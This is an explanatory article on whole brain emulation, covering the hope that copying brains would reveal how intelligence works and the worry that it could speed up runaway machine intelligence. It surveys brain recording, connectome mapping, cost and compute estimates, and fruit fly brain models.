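# Learning how intelligence works by emulating brains, and the risk of runaway machine intelligence

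## The two claims and the terms they rest on

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain into a computer. Researchers would scan one particular brain in fine detail, write software that models its parts and how they interact, and run it. If the model were accurate enough, it would behave as that brain would. Nobody has come close to doing this with a human brain. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) find meaningful progress only in small animals: a roundworm, the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish.

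Brain emulation comes with a hope and a worry. The hope is that a working copy of a brain would show how intelligence works. A neuroscientist could stop the copy, alter one cell and rerun the same events, which she cannot do with a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that many scientists want emulation so they can study, under controlled conditions, how circuits of cells produce perception, memory and decisions.

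The worry is that someone who knows how a brain produces intelligence would have a good start on building a machine that does the same, and that a machine good enough at engineering could design a better one without human help. *Whole brain emulation*, a page from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts this mildly, warning that technology developed for emulation could go into less safe kinds of AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay, is much harsher. It objects to everything researchers would learn on the way to emulating a human, though it expects the finished emulation to be very helpful.

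### Where the claims came from

A single essay from the 1960s already contains both claims. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, meaning rapid growth in machine intelligence caused by machines improving machines. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written of an "explosion" that might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He still favoured building an ultraintelligent machine. The 1965 essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, though he added the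 condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Good thought that designers would need to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both, and he guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain and of a whole man might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, but he doubted that anyone would provide more than about £100 million.

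The ideas of an intelligence explosion and of copying brains then developed largely separately. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list writers on the explosion from Alan Turing in 1950 to Vernor Vinge in 1993 and beyond. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to model small units of the brain before they learned to build human-level AI. He predicted a sharp transition to a world dominated by "uploads", people running as software.

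The standard technical account of brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It sets out the capabilities the project would need, a sequence of milestones from worm to human, and the assumptions that could turn out false. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats brain emulation and ordinary AI research as two of several routes to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to the book, gives his definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In an article for The Conversation in September 2014, Bostrom wrote that work on emulation would probably "spill over" into AI before it produced even a crude copy of a human mind.

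### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that gathers signals from other neurons and, when they add up to enough, fires a brief electrical pulse along a thin fibre. The junction where that fibre meets the next neuron is a synapse. A synapse's strength is the size of the electrical response that a given signal produces in the receiving cell. Strength varies between synapses and changes with use. Some of these changes fade quickly, while the longer-lasting ones develop over minutes to hours. A learning rule is the process by which connections change with experience. If a modeller leaves it out, the result is a frozen emulation, which can react to events but cannot learn from them.

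The cortex is the folded outer sheet of a mammal's brain, and it handles much of perception, planning and, in people, speech. It is so dense that one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contains, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses that software could detect, or more than 4,000 per neuron. Deeper structures, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, hold most of an animal's innate drives, the motives and reactions it is born with that shape what it learns to want.

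A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Biologists published one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the field still lacked detailed measurements of how those neurons behave electrically. This gap is typical because nearly all connectomes are made with electron microscopes, which show which cells connect but reveal little of the chemistry that sets how strong a synapse is or how readily a cell fires. An emulation therefore needs a connectome and much more information about how the cells and synapses work.

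### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation from emulation, though many people use the words interchangeably. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes by which the system does it. The difference matters for anyone who hopes to learn something from a copy.

Their formal version describes a system with state $x$. At each time step, a rule $f$ takes the current state and the input $I$ and gives the next state, so that $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, while another rule turns the state into output, $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A model of the system has its own state $X$ and its own rules $F$ and $G$. The model simulates the system if, given the same inputs and a matching starting state, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the system if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$, allowing for a one-to-one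 relabelling of the states. This extra condition excludes a model that produces the right outputs through an unrelated mechanism.

Read strictly, this standard would rule out emulating any brain. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the original might well have done.

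Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if you ask it about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that it had none.

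Software that emulates an old computer reproduces the stored bits and what happens to them, and ignores the electronics underneath. Nobody knows which details of a brain an emulation must reproduce and which it can ignore. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, quotes a scientist named Brown who sees no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means.

### Whole copies, partial copies and borrowed ideas

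"Whole" also needs a definition. Zanichelli and colleagues use it for models that include at least 90% of a brain's neurons, though a model can meet this threshold without being accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom instead grade success by behaviour. A "species generic" emulation would show everything a typical member of the species can do and learn, while an "individual" emulation would also keep most of the memories and skills of the brain that researchers scanned. Here, whole brain emulation means the individual kind. The generic kind could be enough for the hope of learning how intelligence works, since nobody needs a particular person's memories to find out how people learn.

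A partial brain emulation reproduces some of what makes a brain intelligent without reproducing the whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom meant physical pieces, such as a retina or a circuit in the visual cortex. The 2026 essay extends the term to any model that captures part of what makes human brains powerful, even a very accurate long-term model of one neuron, and to the methods and knowledge that would let someone build one. This wider meaning is more useful for judging the worry, because AI developers can adopt a method without ever working with a brain scan. It is also loose enough to include a good deal of ordinary neuroscience.

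Developers of brain-inspired AI take principles from biology and implement them in whatever way suits the computer, without copying any particular brain. Bostrom called this "neuromorphic AI". His examples of principles already known were that the brain is a neural network, that it learns from reward and punishment, and that it processes perceptions in layers. He considered this approach a poor route to powerful machines because people can succeed at it without understanding what they have built.

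Confusingly, "neuromorphic" also describes hardware. Fourmilab's review of Bostrom's book uses it for machines whose components work like a brain's, but at electronic speeds. Such chips can run a model quickly or cheaply. Sandberg and Bostrom mention one from 1996 that could update 1.7 billion artificial synapses a second. A brain-like chip can run an emulation, a brain-inspired program or something unrelated to biology, and people don't learn how brains think just by owning one.

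### Copying a program without reading it

When the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, asked Hanson for the short version of his ideas, Hanson described two ways to save a useful program that runs only on an obsolete computer. A programmer can watch the program run, guess how it works, and write new software that works the same way. Or she can write an emulator, which makes a new computer behave like the old one, and move the program across unchanged. Writing the emulator requires thorough knowledge of the old computer but almost none of the program. Brain emulation is an attempt to use the second method on a mind.

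*Against Whole Brain Emulation* gives a good reason to distrust the comparison. People use emulators because the program is usually complicated and the emulator is simpler. With a brain, the "old computer" is living tissue that has no manual, so the emulator may well be the hard part. This is an objection to the idea that copying a brain would be easy. It doesn't support the hope of learning how intelligence works by emulating brains, because someone can move a program without learning how it works.

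In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom treat it as an important hypothesis that emulating a brain requires a database of its low-level parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but little understanding of the whole system. If some large-scale rhythm in the brain turns out to matter for thought, a correct model of the parts will produce it even if no one knows what it is for. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it entirely possible to learn all the parts and interactions "without gaining an insight into how these produce (say) consciousness or intelligence".

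Yet the same roadmap lists a better understanding of the brain among the reasons for doing the work. These positions are compatible only because the roadmap treats the finished emulation as something to run experiments on. Somebody would still have to design the experiments and turn the results into a theory, so a successful emulation does not guarantee the hoped-for explanation.

There is also a dispute about whether copying without understanding is practical. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some functional understanding is necessary, if only to know which data to collect and whether the model is working. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* calls emulation without understanding "totally impractical", and says that the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 arcade game *Pong* at normal speed if it simulates the chip transistor by transistor. The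 roadmap describes the trade-off more generally. Coarser models of the brain need less computing power, but their makers have to understand more. If computing power is the tighter limit, researchers will have to explain much or all of how the brain works before they can copy it.

### The steps from hope to worry

With these terms in place, the route from a copied brain to runaway machine intelligence has four steps:

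1. Researchers copy a brain, or enough of one, and the copy works.
2. They extract from it the principles that make the brain intelligent.
3. Engineers build those principles into machines that are not copies of anybody.
4. The machines take over the work of improving machines, and each gain speeds up the next.

The hope of learning how intelligence works by emulating brains depends on only the first two, while the worry about runaway machine intelligence depends on all four. Any of the four can fail even if the others are sound.

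Copying would fail if the brain's details matter at every scale, however small. Physicists can describe a laser accurately without following its individual atoms, but they cannot ignore the small swirls in a turbulent fluid, because these keep altering the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulence in this respect. Extraction would fail if the copy ran perfectly but researchers understood it no better than the original.

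The principles might also be clear but of little use to engineers. The same commenter points out that large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, are already very good at applying existing knowledge, so decoding what a brain knows would add little. The valuable discovery would be how a brain works out something new. The copies themselves might not be worth much as workers either. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum post of 2026, argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. Self-improvement could slow down instead of speeding up, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, though Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

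The steps also depend on each other less than a numbered list suggests. An unfinished copy might be enough to reveal a principle, which is the point of Bostrom's remark about spilling over, so the worry could come true without the hope being fully met. Self-improvement does not strictly require brain research either, since the leading AI systems of 2026 were not made by copying brains.

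## How a brain is turned into a running computer model

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work of copying a brain into recording what the neurons of a living brain do, mapping how those neurons connect, and writing a program that fits both sets of data. Recording has to come before mapping, because mapping destroys the brain. Mapping has advanced the furthest of the three, but a map gives almost no information about how a brain changes as it learns.

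### Recording living neurons

Modellers use recordings of neural activity to set a model's parameters and, later, to check whether the model behaves like the animal. Electrodes record individual pulses, or spikes, to the millisecond. But a set of electrode probes reaches only a few hundred to a few thousand neurons, and every probe damages the tissue it passes through.

The main alternative is calcium imaging. Researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film the brain through a microscope. They have filmed up to a million neurons of mouse cortex this way, but only at two frames a second, which is too slow to distinguish single spikes in neurons that fire dozens of times a second. Newer proteins respond directly to the cell's voltage and are much faster. One team used them to film roughly 25,000 to 33,000 neurons of a larval zebrafish about 200 times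 a second, though it has presented data from only one fish.

Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual cells. The larval zebrafish comes closest, at about 80% of its brain. Recordings in mammals cover far less. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) calculates that sampling each of a mouse's 70 million neurons 200 times a second would yield 14 billion readings a second. The million-neuron recordings yield about two million readings a second, 7,000 times too few.

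Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future, because physical limits restrict what instruments can pick up from living tissue. Dead tissue doesn't have this problem, since a microscope can image it for years. They therefore plan to learn, in small animals, how to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and chemistry, and then apply the method to large brains, where only structure is available. They call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge, so emulating a human brain currently depends on a method that doesn't exist.

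To develop it, researchers need both kinds of data from the same animal, but very few such datasets exist. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia, recorded about 70,000 neurons of one larval zebrafish for two hours and then scanned the same brain. According to Schons, this has cost more than $10 million since 2019. The other main dataset covers the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. According to *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, the scientists showed the mice films and YouTube videos while recording, then cut the tissue into 25,000 layers.

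### Electron microscopes and swollen tissue

For most connectomes so far, technicians have preserved the brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and imaged each section with an electron microscope. The images are sharp enough to show the thinnest fibres and individual synapses. But they are grey, so two synapses can look identical even if they have different receptors, the proteins that determine how the receiving cell responds to a signal.

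Expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, lets researchers image fine details of brain tissue with a light microscope instead of an electron microscope. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate points closer than about 200 nanometres, and many parts of a neuron are ten or twenty times smaller. So researchers soak the tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent in nappies and let it swell. If it grows twentyfold in each direction, two points that were 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart, and a light microscope can distinguish them. Volume grows by 20³, or 8,000, so a mouse brain of less than half a cubic centimetre would fill about three and a half litres. Fluorescent labels can then mark chosen proteins in colour, showing some of the chemistry that electron microscopy misses.

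Expansion looks more promising for mammals, but it is less proven. Zanichelli and colleagues report one set of experiments with an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres, fine enough to trace every neuron in a piece of mouse cortex. Separate experiments imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes can, but at a resolution too low for such tracing. Nobody has yet combined that speed and resolution with protein labels across a whole mammalian brain.

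### Tracing and proofreading

Software then reconstructs the neurons from the images by lining up the sections and deciding which cell each tiny piece of the volume belongs to. International Business Times Australia reports in *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that, for the newest fruit fly map, Google's engineers first used a generative AI model to fill the gaps between separate blocks of tissue. A second model then traced each neuron from section to section by filling in the spaces between cell membranes.

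Tracing software typically makes two kinds of mistakes. A split breaks one neuron into several pieces, so some of its connections go missing. A merge joins two neurons into one, which creates connections that never existed. Human proofreaders look for both, and their time has been the field's main expense. In 2018, people tracing fly neurons largely by hand needed 11.2 hours per neuron. A later project that started with automatic tracing needed about 19 minutes per neuron, but the whole brain still took 33 person-years.

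Mouse neurons are larger and have many more branches. Schons estimates that proofreading one takes 40 hours or more. At that rate, 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or around 1.4 million working years. He also cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion.

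Two methods may lower that cost. One is PATHFINDER, a tracing program Google released in 2025. It learned the shapes of real neurons from thousands of checked examples, so it can reject a proposed join that would produce an implausible shape. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. If this held across a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's proofreading estimate would fall to roughly $90–260 million.

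The other method is to make the neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, gives each cell a random combination of proteins that works as a barcode. A similar system for flies, called Bitbow, can put any of five fluorescent proteins in any of three parts of the cell, which makes 15 labels that can each be present or absent. Excluding the blank one, there are $2^{15} - 1 = 32{,}767$ possible barcodes. If the fragments on either side of a gap have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron, so software can join them.

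### What researchers have mapped so far

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Most complete map at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain and nerve cord |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, with proofreading under way in 2025 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain, with few neurons proofread |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, or less than a millionth of the brain, barely proofread |

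Mapping has succeeded in the fruit fly. In September 2026, researchers published the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons, as *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo* reports. They had released the data the year before. Janelia Research Campus, in *Male CNS Connectome*, emphasises that the brain and nerve cord come from a single fly. Earlier maps covered the brain of one fly and the nerve cord of another, so nobody could trace a signal from the eye to the legs of the same animal.

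The mapping took about four years, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. The researchers compared the male fly with a female and found 289 neurons only in the male, 71 only in the female, and 138 in both but with different shapes or connections. They cannot yet tell how much wiring varies between flies of the same sex, because so few complete maps exist. Emulating an individual fly would require scanning that fly.

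Progress on the mouse has been slower. Mapping the cubic millimetre took more than 150 scientists seven years. A US National Institutes of Health project aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. News of a "most detailed map" can mislead, because such a map may not show the connections between cells that an emulation needs. *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* (刘, 2026) describes an atlas that divides the mouse motor cortex into 16 subregions, using 547 experiments that traced where signals go. The atlas maps connections between regions, not cells. A connectome of the whole mouse brain still appears to be years away.

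The largest human sample is a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, near the ear. It contains about 16,000 neurons, of which proofreaders had fully checked 104 by the time of the 2025 report. Storage alone would be a serious problem for a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a resolution of 10 nanometres would require one exabyte (a million terabytes) for a mouse brain and more than 2,000 exabytes for a human brain, before compression.

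The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first roundworm connectome to around $100 in recent work on small animals. Schons calculates that to map a whole brain for a billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. He thinks automated proofreading could bring the cost of a first mouse connectome down to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, though elsewhere in the same essay he says $100 million. He extrapolates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices.

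### From a wiring diagram to equations

To make a connectome run, modellers give each neuron an equation. A common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $V$ is the voltage across the cell's outer membrane, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the voltage it settles at when no current arrives, and $I(t)$ is the current arriving from other neurons at time $t$. The resistance $R$ determines how far a given current can push the voltage, and the time constant $\tau$ determines how quickly the voltage responds. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest, while the second pushes it up. When $V$ reaches a threshold $V_{\text{th}}$, the program records a spike, passes it to the neurons downstream and resets $V$.

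Suppose a neuron has a resting voltage of −70 millivolts, a threshold of −50, a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a resistance of 100 megohms. If it receives a steady current of 0.25 nanoamperes, $RI$ is 25 millivolts, which would eventually raise the voltage to −45 if the neuron never fired. A computer calculates the voltage in steps of one millisecond. In the first step it rises by 25/20 = 1.25 millivolts, to −68.75. In the second step it rises by only (25 − 1.25)/20 ≈ 1.19, because charge has begun to leak out. After 31 steps it is about −50.1, and the next step takes it past the threshold, so the neuron fires after about 32 milliseconds. If it resets to −70 and the current continues, it will fire about 31 times a second.

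The connectome contains none of the numbers in that example, and the neuron's behavior depends heavily on them. If the true resistance is 10% lower, the neuron takes 44 milliseconds to fire. If it is 20% lower, the voltage never reaches the threshold and the neuron doesn't fire.

What the connectome does supply is the list of who is connected to whom, the number of synapses in each connection, and the shape of every cell. A whole-brain fly model published in 2024 by Philip Shiu and colleagues, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, shows how modellers fill in the rest. The strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is

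$$w_{ij} = W\,s_j\,n_{ij}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses, which comes straight from the connectome. The sign $s_j$ is +1 if neuron $j$ excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, and the modellers took it from software that predicts which signalling chemical each neuron releases. The scale $W$ is a single number for the entire brain. They tuned it until one well-studied feeding circuit responded to sugar as it should.

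They used values from earlier experiments or made simplifying assumptions for the remaining quantities. Every neuron in the model was silent until something stimulated it, which isn't true of real brains. They left out gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. They also treated dopamine and serotonin as plain excitatory signals, although in an animal these chemicals can alter how whole circuits behave.

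Recordings can replace some of the guesses, but often many different settings would produce the same recorded activity. To choose between them, experimenters have to interfere with the brain, for instance by using light to switch on one engineered neuron and watching which others respond. In a fly brain of 140,000 neurons there are about 20 billion ordered pairs to test. Only 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so if unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, the number falls to about two million, which would still be a huge programme of experiments for one insect.

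More detailed models track the channels that let charged particles through the membrane, or divide each neuron into compartments with their own voltages. They can reproduce more of what a cell does, but they need more measurements that nobody has. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the summary of the State of Brain Emulation Report, identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

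### Why the models do not learn

The fly model's connection strengths stay fixed while it runs. Nearly all present brain models are frozen emulations like this one, or include only brief, limited changes. This is partly because researchers obtain a connectome by slicing and scanning a dead brain, which captures it at only one moment. To find a learning rule, they would need to know the strength of the same synapse at two different times and what both neurons did in between.

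Changes in a synapse's strength are harder to model the longer they last. After a burst of use, a synapse becomes stronger or weaker for between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Experimenters can follow this with electrodes in one session, and modellers have standard equations for it. Under a popular rule for changes that last for hours, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens when the order is reversed. The rule comes largely from laboratory experiments in which scientists paired the spikes artificially, so it may not describe what happens during an animal's ordinary day.

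Longer-lasting changes also depend on chemistry that the usual equations omit. Larval zebrafish, for example, cannot learn to ignore a repeated harmless stimulus long-term unless their cells make new proteins. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs affect memory. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones, so the wiring diagram goes out of date.

Recordings are far too short to follow all this. One team filmed a few neurons in flies for 30 seconds every five minutes over a week, collecting about 15 hours of data. For larval zebrafish, Zanichelli and colleagues say that no substantive dataset on changing connections exists. Small mistakes in a learning rule would also build up. If a rule made a synapse 1% too strong each hour and nothing corrected the error, the synapse would be 2.7 times its correct strength after 100 hours.

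Scientists could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and destroy them at different times to measure their chemistry. Each neuron would yield one measurement, in conditions unlike those in a brain. A 2026 memo on emulation and AI puts the cost at roughly $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million. No one knows how many would be enough. This is the most serious gap in the process for people who hope to find out how intelligence works, because a copy that cannot learn leaves out much of what they want to explain.

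### How much computing power a human brain needs

The same memo starts its estimate for a human brain from $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second, using data from the 2025 report. This figure assumes the program updates everything 10,000 times a second. Each of the 86 billion neurons is modelled in five compartments and needs about 3.5 million operations a second, or $3 \times 10^{17}$ for all of them. Each of the 170 trillion synapses needs eight operations per update, which adds $1.36 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second, about 98% of the total.

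Most of that work is wasted. If the average neuron fires about once a second, nearly all its synapses are idle at any given update. A program could instead update each synapse only when a spike arrives, using about 100 operations each time. The synapses would then need only $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, and the total would in theory fall about 44-fold. The memo allows for a 10-fold to 50-fold reduction, because the chips would have to fetch scattered data and send spikes to one another.

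Adding learning pushes the estimate back up. The memo's central guess is that learning would double the computing and memory needed for each synapse, but this is little more than a placeholder because the learning rules are unknown. If individual molecules turned out to matter, every figure here would be far too low.

Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Even without learning, the state of all the synapses takes up about 2.7 million gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, holds 80 gigabytes, so the data would fill about 34,000 of them. The memo estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips, after allowing for learning, less precise numbers and the removal of weak synapses. Nobody has shown that a brain model would still behave properly without its weak synapses. Schons estimates 20,000 chips for a model with very simple neurons, and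 warns that the chips would spend most of their time moving data.

Estimates of the computation needed to emulate a mouse brain vary widely depending on what the modeller counts. Zanichelli and colleagues give about $10^{14}$ operations a second, while Schons gives 5 to 10 × $10^{15}$. The lower figure is about what the neurons would need if simulating the synapses took no computation.

The nearest thing to a full-scale test came in 2024, when researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so about five minutes of brain time took around ten hours. Each neuron had only 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number. The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells. They showed that computers can handle a network of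 this size, but the network was not a copy of anyone's brain.

### Dates and budgets

Schons thinks a well-tested emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could be built in three to eight years with about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for around a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He admits the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

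The human budget looks optimistic even by his own numbers, because it is smaller than the $100 billion he extrapolates for the first human connectome alone. It would be enough only if scanning became much cheaper in the meantime. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, assembled from many individuals' data, so they would not be whole brain emulations in the sense of copies of one particular person. AI could speed up tracing and model fitting, but Schons doubts that it would shorten the whole project as much, since people or robots would still have to preserve, cut, stain and image the tissue.

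## What experiments on fruit fly brain models have taught

Several groups have built partial emulations of fruit flies from fly connectomes, though nobody has emulated a whole fly. A few of these models have correctly predicted facts about living flies that biologists did not know. They are the best test so far of whether copying a brain helps anyone understand it.

### What experimenters can do to a model

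Biologists can use light to switch on engineered neurons in a living fly, a technique called optogenetics, but only in cell types for which they have bred a suitable line of flies. In a model, an experimenter can activate or silence any neuron by changing a number. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated the taste of sugar and silenced 200 neurons one at a time to find which ones mattered. They ran each experiment 30 times, and one simulated second took about five minutes on a single processor thread.

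A living fly gets hungry, gets tired and remembers earlier trials, so no two trials are exactly alike. A model can start every trial from the same state with the same input, so any difference in the outcome must come from what the experimenter changed. Experimenters can also rewire the model, for instance by shuffling its connections to see whether the real arrangement matters.

The most useful experiment for understanding intelligence is to remove biological detail from a brain model until the behaviour fails. A brain contains many things that serve growth, repair or energy supply, or that remain from earlier evolution. If a modeller deletes a cell, a chemical or the exact strengths of the synapses and the behaviour survives, then the behaviour didn't need that detail, at least in the model. If the behaviour fails, she puts the detail back and tries removing another. The details left at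 the end are candidates for what the behaviour needs.

### Cutting a walking circuit down to three neurons

In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the fly's nerve cord, which does roughly the job of a spinal cord. They modelled 4,604 neurons involved in controlling the front legs. Nobody had measured properties such as each cell's firing threshold, so they drew values at random from plausible ranges and repeated the simulation many times.

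They then switched on 933 of the descending neurons one at a time. These neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Only 37 produced a clear rhythm in the neurons that drive the leg muscles. One of the strongest was a type called DNg100, which other biologists had already used to make headless flies walk.

With DNg100 switched on, the program silenced one neuron at a time, picking less active ones more often. It deleted the neuron if the rhythm continued and restored it if the rhythm stopped. Each run ended when the program could delete no more neurons without stopping the rhythm. Of 1,024 runs, 636 ended with the same three neurons.

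Three neurons, labelled E1, E2 and I1, turn a steady command from DNg100 into a rhythm. DNg100 excites E1, which excites E2. E2 then excites I1, an inhibitory neuron that silences both E1 and E2 after a short delay. Without input from E2, I1 also stops firing, and the cycle starts again.

When Pugliese and colleagues repeated the procedure on a female fly's nerve cord, most runs ended with four neurons. These again included E1 and E2, but the inhibitory neuron was different. The rhythm therefore seems to require those two excitatory cells and some source of delayed inhibition, but the specific inhibitory cell seems to matter less. The rhythm also persisted despite random errors of up to 10% in the synapse counts.

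Experiments on living flies support part of this. The model predicted that another type of descending neuron, DNb08, would produce rhythmic leg movements, and it did when the team activated those neurons with light. But The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports that an independent group, which traced the wiring by another method, found a five-neuron network that shares only one neuron with the three-neuron circuit. Three neurons are enough to produce a rhythm in the simulation, but the model failed to coordinate the left and right legs, which walking also requires.

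### Feeding and grooming in a whole-brain model

Shiu and colleagues modelled the whole central brain. They took the wiring from FlyWire, a connectome of a female fly, and represented all 127,400 proofread neurons as identical leaky integrate-and-fire cells. In the model, one spike through one synapse raises the receiving cell's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. The firing threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so a resting cell fires only if the equivalent of about 160 synapses excites it at once.

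When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs. This control shows that not just any large network would have produced the result.

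The team then activated 106 types of neuron in the feeding region, first in the model and then with light in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis lift, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did.

Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e helped attract flies to mild salt. The model instead predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but less strongly than bitter taste does. In living flies, activating either the Ir94e neurons or the bitter-sensing neurons reduced the response to weak sugar, but only activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response to strong sugar, as predicted.

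The team also tested the model on grooming, to see whether it worked for anything besides taste. A fly brushes its antennae when neurons in them detect a disturbance. Two groups of these neurons connect to the same grooming cell, aBN1, through similar numbers of synapses, 103 and 78. Recordings from living flies confirmed the model's prediction that only the first group strongly activates aBN1, a difference one might not expect from the synapse counts alone. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the second group's signal, but nobody has yet tested that explanation in a fly.

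The model also missed the role of a neuron called Phantom, probably because Phantom inhibits other cells, which are often already silent in the model. It missed Usnea too, a neuron that matters for feeding in real flies. The team suspected that Usnea communicates through neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that the model leaves out. When they disabled a gene needed to process neuropeptides only in Usnea, feeding suffered just as it did when they silenced the neuron.

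*Connectomes*, a 2026 review, argues that a model with neurons this simple can make predictions only about populations of neurons, not single cells. The grooming result is at least one exception, because a fly has only one aBN1 neuron on each side of its brain.

### What the accuracy figure means

Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91% were right. Futurism and an announcement by a co-founder of the company Eon Systems, which Human Progress reposted, both give 95% and describe it as accuracy in predicting motor behaviour.

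The higher figure may come from the light-activation tests alone, in which 101 of 106 predictions were right, or 95%. Always predicting no effect would still have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87%, because most of those cell types had no effect on the proboscis. The model was right on 84% of its other predictions.

These are mostly yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar or whether silencing it reduces feeding. They don't measure how closely the model's activity resembles a fly's, and Shiu and colleagues do not expect its firing rates to be accurate. The tests covered only taste and antennal grooming, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how much of a fly's overall behavior the model reproduces.

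The team also tested how the model's results changed under different assumptions. Making every synapse 30% weaker or stronger reduced accuracy only to 85% or 88%. But when they treated the signalling chemical glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and false alarms in the light-activation tests rose from 1% to 16%. These behaviours therefore depend much more on whether a connection excites or inhibits than on its exact strength.

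### What wiring and training each contribute to vision

Jakob Macke, who helped build a model of the fly's visual system, told Michigan Public (2024) that a connectome shows how information could flow from A to B, but not which route it takes. His team tried to work out the route by training the model on a task the real circuit performs.

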